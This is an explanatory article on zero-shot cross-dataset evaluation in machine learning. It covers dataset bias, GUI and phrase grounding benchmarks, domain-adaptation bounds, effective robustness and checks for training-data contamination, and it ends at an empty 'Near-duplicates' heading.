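# Zero-shot domain transfer as an evaluation method: what benchmarks without training splits show about generalisation

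## What a benchmark without a training split is and why it is used

In zero-shot domain transfer, researchers test a machine-learning system on a dataset from a different domain than its training data, without first training it on any examples from that dataset. The training data is the source, the new dataset is the target, and the system's score on the target is the transfer score. Researchers use the method to find out whether a system has learned a skill that works in many settings or only patterns specific to its training data.

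Some benchmarks contain only test items, so systems can only be evaluated on them zero-shot. Others include training data that the evaluator does not use. In both cases, people usually take a good score as evidence that the system generalises. This is often reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about the system and the benchmark that nobody can verify from the score alone.

### Training, validation and test splits

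Most machine-learning datasets are divided into three splits. Developers fit the system's parameters on the training split and use the validation split for choices that fitting does not settle, such as how long to train or which version to keep. They hold back the test split until the end and use it to compute the reported score. This guards against memorisation, because a system that has only stored the answers to its training examples will fail on new examples.

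Benchmark builders usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets. The test items are new, but they share their image sources, search terms and annotation rules with the training items. Suppose every photograph of a boat in a collection shows the boat on water. A classifier that detects water instead of boats will do as well on the test split as on the training split. Torralba and Efros (2011) raise this worry about boats in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, and note that a classifier needs many boatless rivers and lakes among its negative examples before it has to attend to the boat. If the collection lacks such pictures, so does its test split, and the score does not show whether the classifier detects boats or water.

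A careless split between training and test data can hide even more. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) discuss Android in the Wild, a dataset of recorded smartphone tasks. Earlier work had split the recordings at random, so the same instructions appeared in both training and testing, with about 20 similar recordings for each. SeeClick, their model for operating phones and computers from screenshots, scored 76.2 on that split. When they split the data again so that the test instructions were new, it scored 59.3. They also kept only one recording per instruction, so some of the 17-point difference may be due to the smaller training set.

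### What happens when the test comes from elsewhere

In 2011, almost nobody in object recognition trained on one dataset and tested on another. That year, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. Even when the images were cropped to show only cars, from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. Dataset style means regularities like these, which come from how people made a dataset.

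The main experiment measured how much such regularities reduce performance on other datasets. The two researchers used six datasets with cars and people marked: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. They trained classifiers, which decide whether an image contains the object, and detectors, which also locate it, on each dataset. They then ran every system on the test images of all six. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system ranks true instances above everything else.

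| Object and task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car, detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person, classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Person, detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

(The paper prints a 48% drop for car detection, but its own averages give 38%.)

The averages combine very different cases. The car classifier trained on MSRC scored 68.4 on MSRC and 9.3 on SUN09, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC lost only 7% of its score when tested on other datasets. Two person classifiers did better on other datasets than on their own. ImageNet's, for example, scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere. That average is high largely because of Caltech-101 and MSRC, the easiest targets in the study. So a high transfer score can come from an easy target as well as from a capable system.

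Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Collectors prefer certain kinds of scene, and photographers frame objects in habitual ways (an image search for "mug" returned mugs with almost all the handles on the right). Annotators use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Datasets also differ in their negative examples, which represent everything other than the target object. Torralba and Efros measured the effect of this last difference by testing detectors against negative examples pooled from all six datasets. Detectors for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost between 15% and 22% of their scores, while those for the other three lost little or nothing. They held the datasets, and not only the algorithms, responsible, because no reasonable system trained on a dataset that defines a car as the rear view of a racing car will recognise a family sedan from the side as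 a car.

These systems used hand-designed visual features and at most 500 positive training examples, so the sizes of their drops are weak evidence about neural networks. The same pattern did appear in neural networks, however. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019) compared networks that estimate the distance of every pixel from a single photograph. On three of the targets, a pixel counted as wrong if its estimated depth was off by a factor of more than 1.25. One network trained on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, got 5.5% of pixels wrong on KITTI and 33.3% wrong on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes. A network trained on NYU got 8.7% wrong on NYU and 61.6% wrong on KITTI. The researchers' own model, trained on five other datasets, got 23.9% wrong on KITTI and 9.6% wrong on NYU. It did worse on KITTI than the network trained there, but it had the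 best average rank across six targets.

They called their protocol zero-shot cross-dataset transfer. They trained a model on some datasets and tested it, without fine-tuning, on others it had never seen. They believe this predicts real-world performance better than testing on a held-out portion of the training collection. Their results clearly show that a same-dataset score can mislead. It is harder to show that transfer scores track real-world performance, because evaluators can only measure that performance with another dataset, which may have biases of its own.

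### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call a test "zero-shot" when it uses unseen classes, unseen datasets or unseen tasks, so a test can be zero-shot in one sense but not another.

In computer vision, "zero-shot" long referred to recognising unseen classes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied classification where no class appears in both training and testing. Their system learns to recognise attributes such as shape and colour. A person then describes a new class by its attributes, and the system identifies members of that class without having trained on any pictures of them. To test this, they assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. This definition allows the training and test photographs to come from the same collection, so a system can do well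 by relying on the style of that collection.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, widens the term "zero-shot" to cover unseen datasets. CLIP learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs collected on the internet. To classify an image, it compares the image with the name of each class in the dataset and picks the closest. On ImageNet it reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on them. CLIP's training pictures presumably included many dogs and bananas, but it had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

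The use of "zero-shot" to refer to unseen tasks comes from work on language models. GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained only to predict text and then tested on tasks such as translation and summarisation without further training. The CLIP paper uses testing on unseen datasets as a proxy for testing on unseen tasks, and acknowledges that it is an imperfect one. One of the paper's datasets, SVHN, measures a recognisable task, reading street numbers in Google Street View photographs, but it is much less clear what real task CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, measures. On datasets like CIFAR-10, a zero-shot test mostly checks robustness to distribution shift, meaning any systematic difference between source and target data.

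Zero-shot domain transfer is zero-shot in the dataset sense, meaning that the system has not trained on examples from the target dataset. It may have trained extensively on the same task, and on the same classes, using other data.

CLIP's developers also measured the effect of training on the target dataset. They kept CLIP's image features fixed and fitted a simple classifier to them on ImageNet's training split. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets of natural images with overlapping classes fell slightly. Accuracy did improve noticeably on one of the seven, ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's collection process. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* leaves open whether the classifier had exploited accidental patterns in the data. Either way, an evaluator who looked only at ImageNet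 would have seen an improvement that did not, on average, carry over to the other datasets.

### The running case: finding what a phrase describes

Grounding is the task of finding the region of an image or screen that a phrase or instruction describes. It is a good running example because researchers have measured how its datasets differ in phrasing and annotation, and because it applies to both photographs and computer screens, which look very different.

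In photographs, the task is called referring expression comprehension. A referring expression is a phrase meant to pick out one thing in a scene, such as "a lady standing next to a man wearing a blue suit and tie", an example from the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020). The expression must rule out distractors, which are other objects of the same category as the target, in this case any other women in the picture. An ordinary object detector works from a fixed list of categories, but here the system receives a free-text query at test time and has to use the wording to choose between similar objects.

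The system answers with a rectangle, and the evaluator compares it with the rectangle an annotator drew. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a predicted box P and a true box T:

IoU(P, T) = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

An answer usually counts as correct when IoU exceeds 0.5. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The IoU is 0.67, so the answer counts as correct. With a shift of 40 pixels, the overlap is 6,000, the union is 14,000 and the IoU is 0.43, so the answer counts as incorrect, although the predicted box still covers 60% of the target. When the boxes are the same size and shifted only sideways, IoU falls to 0.5 at a shift of one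 third of their width.

GUI grounding is the same task on a graphical user interface. The query is an instruction such as "View the new album of Jony J", and the answer is usually a point to click. Cheng and colleagues score it by click accuracy, the share of test items where the predicted point falls inside the true element's box. If a system returns a box, they use its centre. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the width and height of the screen. If a button extends from 0.40 to 0.55 horizontally and from 0.35 to 0.45 vertically, a click at (0.49, 0.40) is correct and one at (0.57, 0.40) is wrong. The system does not have to predict the button's size, and a click near the edge counts as much as one in the middle, though small icons leave little room for error. A click accuracy of 70% therefore does not indicate the same skill as a box accuracy of 70%.

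### Benchmarks with no training split and training splits left unused

Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot, a GUI grounding benchmark that consists only of test items. It has more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions, covering iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Four computer science graduate students captured screens during their routine use of phones and computers, drew boxes around elements that people often click, and wrote an English command for each. For the web portion, they used several types of site from WebArena, an existing test environment for web agents.

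SeeClick states that the samples were curated to be new and absent from existing training resources. The claim rests on how the annotators gathered the material. Screens captured by hand from someone's own phone are unlikely to have been in a training set. The case is a little weaker for the web screens, since the WebArena sites were already public. The statement dates from January 2024, so it cannot cover models trained after ScreenSpot went online.

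General models did badly on the benchmark at its release. Qwen-VL, which could already locate objects in photographs from a description, averaged 5.2%, and GPT-4V averaged 16.2%. SeeClick, which is Qwen-VL trained further on about a million examples, mostly from web pages and mobile screens, averaged 53.4%.

Evaluators can also test transfer on a dataset that has a training split by leaving that split unused. Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PROVE* with referring expressions in photographs. PROVE is a small network that sits on top of an unchanged CLIP model and estimates how much of each image patch belongs to the thing described. They trained it on about 209,000 examples from the training split of gRefCOCO, a dataset of referring expressions, and used the validation split to choose between versions. They then tested it on gRefCOCO's test splits and on two datasets reserved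 for zero-shot transfer: 9,905 examples from Flickr30k Entities and 10,004 from PhraseCut.

PROVE marks patches instead of drawing a box, so its evaluation uses an adapted overlap measure. If the true region contains 20 patches, the evaluation takes the 20 highest-scoring patches and computes IoU between the two sets. It reports the average IoU, not the share of answers with an IoU above 0.5. The table compares PROVE on this measure with CLIP-Surgery, which extracts locations from CLIP without training on grounding data.

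| Test data | PROVE | CLIP-Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| gRefCOCO, people | 0.616 | 0.299 |
| gRefCOCO, objects | 0.538 | 0.310 |
| Flickr30k Entities | 0.527 | 0.457 |
| PhraseCut | 0.354 | 0.403 |

PROVE leads by a wide margin on gRefCOCO and a smaller one on Flickr30k Entities, but it trails on PhraseCut. Nautiyal and colleagues themselves attribute much of the gRefCOCO lead to training on that dataset. Someone who saw only the gRefCOCO results would overrate the method.

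With PhraseCut, an evaluator can later train a second copy of the system on the unused split and measure how much that improves its score. ScreenSpot has no training split, so it does not allow this comparison. But published training splits tend to end up in the large mixtures of public data that developers use to build general models. If a model has been trained on PhraseCut's training split, testing it on PhraseCut no longer measures transfer, even if the evaluator never used that split. The evaluator may not be able to rule this out, because they may know only the last part of the model's training history.

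### From the score to the claim

The argument that people draw from a transfer score has three steps:

1. The system did not train on data from the target dataset.
2. It scores well on that dataset.
3. So it learned something from its source data that carries over to the target.

SeeClick's result on ScreenSpot is a fairly good example of zero-shot domain transfer. Its interface training data came from web pages and mobile screens, with no desktop applications, yet it located 72.2% of the text elements on desktop screens, compared with 5.7% for Qwen-VL, the model it started from. The web and mobile data evidently helped on the desktop, though less with icons, of which SeeClick located 30.0%.

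Even here, the argument depends on premises that the scores alone cannot establish. Judging that a system did well requires a standard of comparison, and 53.4% would look poor without the 5.2% beside it. The claim that the system did not train on the target must also rule out contamination, meaning test items or close copies of them in the training data. The system's developers should not have used the target to guide their work either. CLIP's developers acknowledge that they repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets during development, which a true zero-shot setting would not allow.

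The target must also differ from the source in whatever the claim is about, whether that is phrasing, images or annotation rules. A zero-shot model cannot have learned patterns that hold only in the target dataset, but, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* cautions, it can still exploit accidental patterns that source and target share. A source collected from the web on a large scale is likely to share such patterns with the target. CLIP did well on many datasets but reached only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. When its developers searched the training data, they found almost no images resembling those digits. Some of its success elsewhere may therefore have come from targets that were more like the training data than they seemed.

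The test items must require the ability being tested. If a photograph contains only one dog, a system can find "the brown dog on the left" without understanding "brown" or "left". When a system scores lower on the target domain than on the source domain, the evaluator also needs to know which difference caused the drop, because wording, image resolution and answer format often change together. Finally, a claim about grounding in general needs some reason to think that the 1,200 instructions of ScreenSpot or the 10,000 phrases from PhraseCut resemble untested cases.

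## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare the score with

People could use SeeClick's 53.4% on ScreenSpot to support claims of very different strength: that it can handle many of the benchmark's 1,200 instructions, that it can find things on phone and computer screens, that it would cope with kinds of screen nobody has tried it on, or that it understands descriptions of interface elements however people word them. An evaluator who writes the claim down before running the test knows what other evidence to collect.

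### Four claims and the evidence they need

The weakest claim is that the system works on this dataset. The score supports this claim directly if the test items were not in the training data and there are enough of them. With 1,200 independent items and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. ScreenSpot's real margin is probably a little wider, because each screenshot comes with about two instructions, so the items are not fully independent. The evaluator must also set a threshold or choose a comparison to define what counts as working.

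To claim that the system works on a whole domain, such as phone and computer screens, an evaluator needs at least one more dataset from that domain, made by other people. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes test sets that researchers rebuilt by closely following the original procedure. Small differences in the procedure still changed models' accuracy substantially. The paper also reports results for classifiers that look for tumours in images of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

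A claim about new domains in general needs results from several domains that differ from one another. The evaluator should choose them without regard to the system's strengths. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distance between domains in standard generalisation benchmarks and found them poorly separated. A good average over four such domains may support the claim little more than a good score on one.

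The strongest claim is that the system has a capability that still works when the wording and setting change. Supporting this claim requires tests that change one thing at a time, such as describing the same button in different words or moving it to a redesigned screen, and a baseline that is never given the expression. Such tests are uncommon. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a review of vision-language models, notes that benchmarks rarely vary their prompts systematically, which makes it hard to tell whether models can handle natural paraphrases.

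Adding more datasets does not replace these tests. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets and, separately, by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that sits close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and computed how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

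They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and near 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking models by accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set gave a τ of 0.70 with the shortcut ranking. TriviaQA and AdversarialQA gave higher values, but SearchQA gave only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. An evaluator who used either of the last two would have learned less about shortcuts than from an ordinary same-dataset test. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA lost about 16% of its accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts stopped working, compared with about 3% for a model trained on SQuAD.

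### A bound on target error

Learning theory offers a way to separate the reasons why a system might do worse on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered models that give yes-or-no answers, and worked out how high the target error can be for a model with a known source error. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is:

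ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained model, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, counting only differences that affect how often two models of h's type disagree. The largest gap between the disagreement rates on source inputs and on target inputs, over all pairs of such models, is ½ d(S, T). The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this type can reach.

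An evaluator can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence. Torralba and Efros similarly trained a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from.

The λ term depends on the labels, so it grows when two datasets label the same thing differently. Suppose two grounding datasets contain the same photographs and phrases, and the task is to decide whether a given box is the right one for a phrase. For "the man on the bicycle", the source's annotators boxed only the man, while the target's annotators included the bicycle. If the datasets disagree in this way on 20% of the phrase-and-box pairs, any model must get each of those pairs wrong in one of the datasets, so λ is at least 0.20. The divergence is zero because the inputs are identical. A system that has learned the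 source's convention perfectly makes no errors on the source and gets 20% wrong on the target, which is exactly the maximum the bound allows. The system can find men and bicycles, but it had no way to learn the target's convention.

A simpler bound in the same paper has a separate term for differences in labelling, which Ben-David and colleagues expected to be small in practice. That seems reasonable for spam filtering, one of their examples, since people mostly agree on what spam is. The assumption is less safe for grounding, because annotators have to decide both which object the phrase means and where that object ends.

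The bound is more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast. With a source error of 10%, a half-divergence of 0.35 and a λ of 0.05, it allows a target error of up to 50%, which is no better than guessing at random between two classes. Estimating λ also requires training on labelled target examples, which a benchmark without a training split doesn't set aside.

### Trained models as a reference

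If λ is large, even an excellent system will score well below 100%. Ambiguous phrases and badly drawn boxes lower the highest achievable score further. We can't tell from PROVE's average IoU of 0.354 on PhraseCut alone whether it is close to the best possible result or far below it.

A model trained on the target domain gives some idea of what score is achievable. Its lead over the transferred system reflects both skills that system lacks and conventions it could not have known. The comparison is cleanest when both systems start from the same model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on CLIP's own features, on ImageNet and many other datasets. Zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points lower than the classifier on most datasets. It came within 3 points on only five, and both scored above 90% on all five.

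CLIP's developers also estimated how many labelled examples per class a classifier trained on the same features would need to match zero-shot CLIP. The median was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one on some datasets to 184 on another. Two similar transfer scores may therefore represent very different savings in annotation.

Another of their comparisons is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 they compared zero-shot CLIP with a classifier trained on each dataset using features from ResNet-50, a standard network. CLIP scored higher on 16 of 27 datasets. The table shows some of the results.

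| Zero-shot CLIP compared with the trained classifier | Datasets |
|---|---|
| More than 20 points ahead | Stanford Cars, Food101 |
| 14.5 and 7.7 points ahead | Kinetics700 and UCF101 (actions in video) |
| Slightly ahead | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, PASCAL VOC 2007 |
| More than 10 points behind | Flowers102, FGVC Aircraft |
| Clearly behind | EuroSAT and RESISC45 (satellite images), PatchCamelyon (tumours), CLEVRCounts (counting objects), GTSRB (traffic signs), KITTI Distance (distance to the nearest car) |

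CLIP's developers suspected that results varied widely on fine-grained tasks, such as telling cars or flowers apart, mostly because the systems' training data contained different amounts of relevant material. The count of 16 wins also depends on the choice of datasets, a collection the developers called "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and acknowledged had developed alongside CLIP. And the trained classifier was a modest baseline, since it scored well below the best systems on most of the datasets.

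*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives a similar comparison on four datasets, and CLIP scores higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on all of them. The textbook warns readers to treat this as a comparison of two systems. CLIP and the ResNets differ in training data, architecture and method, so the result does not show which difference mattered. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem about methods for generalising to new domains, where benchmark scores may be rising because of better methods or because of stronger pre-trained models. SeeClick was built from Qwen-VL, so comparing those two models avoids much of this problem.

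### People as a reference

Human scores help show whether the target is harder than the source for people as well as for models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 standard ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, a later reconstruction of ImageNet's test set. All 78 scored lower on the new images. People classify the two sets about equally well, so harder images or wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop.

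But a human score depends on what the people know. CLIP's developers asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog in 3,669 photographs. Without example pictures, they averaged 53.7%, compared with 93.5% for zero-shot CLIP. After they saw one picture of each breed, their average rose to 75.7%, almost entirely because they did better on images they had been unsure about. The participants did not know many of the breed names, while CLIP had trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, so the gap does not show that CLIP sees better than people. In grounding, most adults already know the words in a phrase like "the man in the blue hat", so a human score would mostly reflect ambiguous phrases and carelessly drawn boxes.

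Two systems can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses human accuracy to grade how severely an image has been distorted. On the images that people found easiest, models were typically more accurate than people. At moderate distortion, people's errors were more similar to each other's than to the models'. An evaluator who wants to claim human-like performance should therefore compare which items people and models get wrong, as well as how many.

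### Effective robustness

Two systems can reach the same target score from very different source scores. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to account for this. It is the difference between a model's accuracy on the target and the accuracy expected from its source score.

The expectation comes from a pattern across many models. Miller and colleagues trained models on one dataset, tested each on that dataset and on a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect line) for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years. On several pairs of datasets, changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved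 a model along the line but rarely off it.

In symbols, the effective robustness of a model f is:

ρ(f) = acc_T(f) − β(acc_S(f))

Here acc_S and acc_T are accuracy on the source and the target, and β converts a source accuracy into an expected target accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a line to standard models on the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

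logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose that for some pair of grounding datasets the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2. The odds of a correct answer are then half as high on the target as on the source. Two invented models both score 75% on the target:

| | Source accuracy | Odds on source | Expected odds on target | Expected target accuracy | Actual target accuracy | Effective robustness |
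|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 75% | −6.8 points |

Model A does better than its source score predicts and Model B does worse. Someone who only wants to use a model on this target can ignore that difference, since both are right 75% of the time. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether A's training method helps with distribution shift. Even then, A's advantage might have a more ordinary explanation, such as training data that happened to include images like the target's.

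A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on the target. Taori and colleagues therefore paired the measure with relative robustness, the change in target accuracy from a training method. Models trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so they were on average less accurate on the target than the original models.

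### When the models have different training data

Measuring effective robustness requires a source score, and the right choice is not obvious when two models have different sources. CLIP's developers used ImageNet accuracy as the source score for both CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers. By that measure, zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted datasets.

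In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of source test can decide which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the target. The YFCC models looked more robust when the source test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was a test set made from YFCC. A model tends to score low on a source test that does not match its training data, which lowers its expected score on the target, and the model then easily beats that expectation.

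Their remedy is to use a source test for each training dataset and predict target accuracy from both scores. Instead of a line, they fit a plane:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

With this change, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Models trained on LAION, another web collection, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four targets when ImageNet was the only source test, and 0.00 when the researchers added a LAION test. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The predictions also became much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, R² for the comparison involving LAION rose from 0.216 to 0.982. But LAION-trained models that the researchers had downloaded and left out of the fit still beat the prediction on ImageNet-R by 7.49 points.

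The remedy works only if the evaluator knows what each model trained on and can build a test set from it, which rules out models with private training data. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two sources are more similar to each other than to the target. This assumption may not hold for web-trained models, since Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that the LAION data contains close matches for images in tests meant to be unlike ImageNet.

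### Does the trend hold?

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions from the start. In the tumour data, a model's source accuracy barely predicted its accuracy at the new hospital, so no line could supply an expected score. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one way the relationship can reverse. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels. Among such models, higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy. They proved a lower bound on target error for a linear classifier under these conditions and produced the effect with real data.

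More recently, researchers have asked whether the trend reflects the benchmarks more than the models. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that learns to call any animal on grass a cow. This shortcut, like detecting water instead of boats, keeps working if the target has the same backgrounds, so the trend still looks strong. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and showed that the trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the trend. On this account, a strong trend is a reason to doubt that the benchmark tests for shortcuts.

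An average over the whole target can also hide groups of items on which the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each target for items on which better source accuracy went with worse target accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a selected 55,000. The largest such subset was 30% of the target in VLCS, a benchmark built from four photograph collections, and 6% in PACS, which uses sketches as its target.

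A search for negative correlations is likely to find some by luck, so the researchers selected items using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation was still negative, even when the two groups had different architectures. It stayed positive on random subsets and was almost zero on the items that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. It is less clear what the selected X-rays have in common. One label for pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) was modestly more common among them, at 68% compared with 61% in the full set.

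The trend also concerns only accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 ImageNet models detected inputs unlike their training data. Detection improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined very slightly at higher accuracies.

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated their X-ray and photograph analyses with zero-shot vision-language models and found only positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as evidence of robustness. These models had not been deliberately trained on either the source or the target, so both may have been new to them, or both may have been in their web data. The same uncertainty affects a general model tested on ScreenSpot. Without a known source, the evaluator has no source score to compare with and must use another reference, such as human accuracy or the same model's score before its interface training.

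## Checking what the model had already seen

A benchmark without a training split has no official training examples, but its contents can still appear in a model's training data. Its photographs may already be in a web collection with different captions, or its screenshots may show software that appears in thousands of training images. Once the test items are public, anyone can download them and train on them. An evaluator therefore has to compare the benchmark with the training data at several levels, because the training data may cover some aspects of the benchmark but not others.

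| What training data and test share | Example in grounding | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | The same screenshot, instruction and box | Match image hashes and text |
| The same images with new annotations | One photograph with phrases from two datasets | Match the images and ignore the text |
| Near-duplicates | The same window with a different menu open | Search for the closest training images and inspect them |
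| The same applications or subject matter | Other screens from the same spreadsheet program | List applications or count objects, then score familiar and unfamiliar ones separately |
| The same task format | An instruction goes in and click coordinates come out | Give every model the same practice |

A model may legitimately have learned the software and format that a benchmark uses. This is not contamination, but it narrows the claim that a score supports. If a model has trained on many LibreOffice screens, its score on new ones is good evidence that it can handle LibreOffice but weak evidence that it can handle software it has never seen.

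### Identical items and reused images

Exact copies are the easiest to find because identical files have the same file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Saving a screenshot in another format changes its file hash, so evaluators also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. They then compare the instructions and boxes attached to any matching images.

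Dataset builders often re-annotate existing images because collecting new ones costs more. The photographs in gRefCOCO, the dataset used to train PROVE, come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. PhraseCut, one of PROVE's transfer targets, takes its photographs from Visual Genome, which also drew on COCO. Some photographs could therefore appear in both datasets with different phrases, and an evaluator can find them by matching image identifiers. A model trained on such a photograph wasn't given the test answer, but it may have learned where some of the objects are.

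*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a more complicated case because its benchmark and training set both use screenshots from OSWorld, a test environment in which AI agents carry out tasks on a real desktop system. The benchmark, OSWorld-G, uses screenshots from earlier models' runs, and annotators wrote instructions and drew boxes for 564 test items. The training set, JEDI, includes screenshots from agent runs in OSWorld and in WindowsAgentArena, a similar environment for Windows. An object detector marked the elements on these screenshots, and models such as GPT-4o and Claude helped to describe them.

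The passages on how the researchers collected the two sets of screenshots give no rule for keeping the runs separate. This doesn't show that the sets share any screenshots, but two agents attempting the same OSWorld task start from the same state, so their runs can produce nearly identical screens even if no files match exactly.

The size of the possible overlap depends on whether we count images, question-and-answer pairs or conversations. OSWorld supplied only 2,000 of JEDI's more than half a million images, but these are full screens with many elements. Together with 903 screenshots from WindowsAgentArena, they produced about 1.03 million question-and-answer pairs, roughly a quarter of JEDI's 4 million. The researchers packed pairs about the same screenshot into long conversations, and conversations from these two sources make up only about 3% of the total.

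Training on JEDI and other data raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G and from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software. The larger gain on OSWorld-G could come from the origin it shares with some of the training data. It could also come from the design of that data, which targets skills that OSWorld-G tests, such as operating sliders and placing a cursor between two letters. Xie, Deng and colleagues released both JEDI and OSWorld-G, so other researchers can search them for matching screenshots. They could also train a second model without the 2,000 OSWorld screenshots and see how much of the gain remains.

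The same question applies to the paper's tests of complete agents. With GPT-4o planning each step and JEDI-7B choosing where to click, the agent completed 27.0% of OSWorld tasks and 33.7% of WindowsAgentArena tasks, compared with 5.0% and 9.4% for GPT-4o alone. JEDI-7B had been trained on screens from both environments. The improvement is just as useful to someone who wants an agent for those environments, but the results don't show how much of it would carry over to others.

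### Near-duplicates

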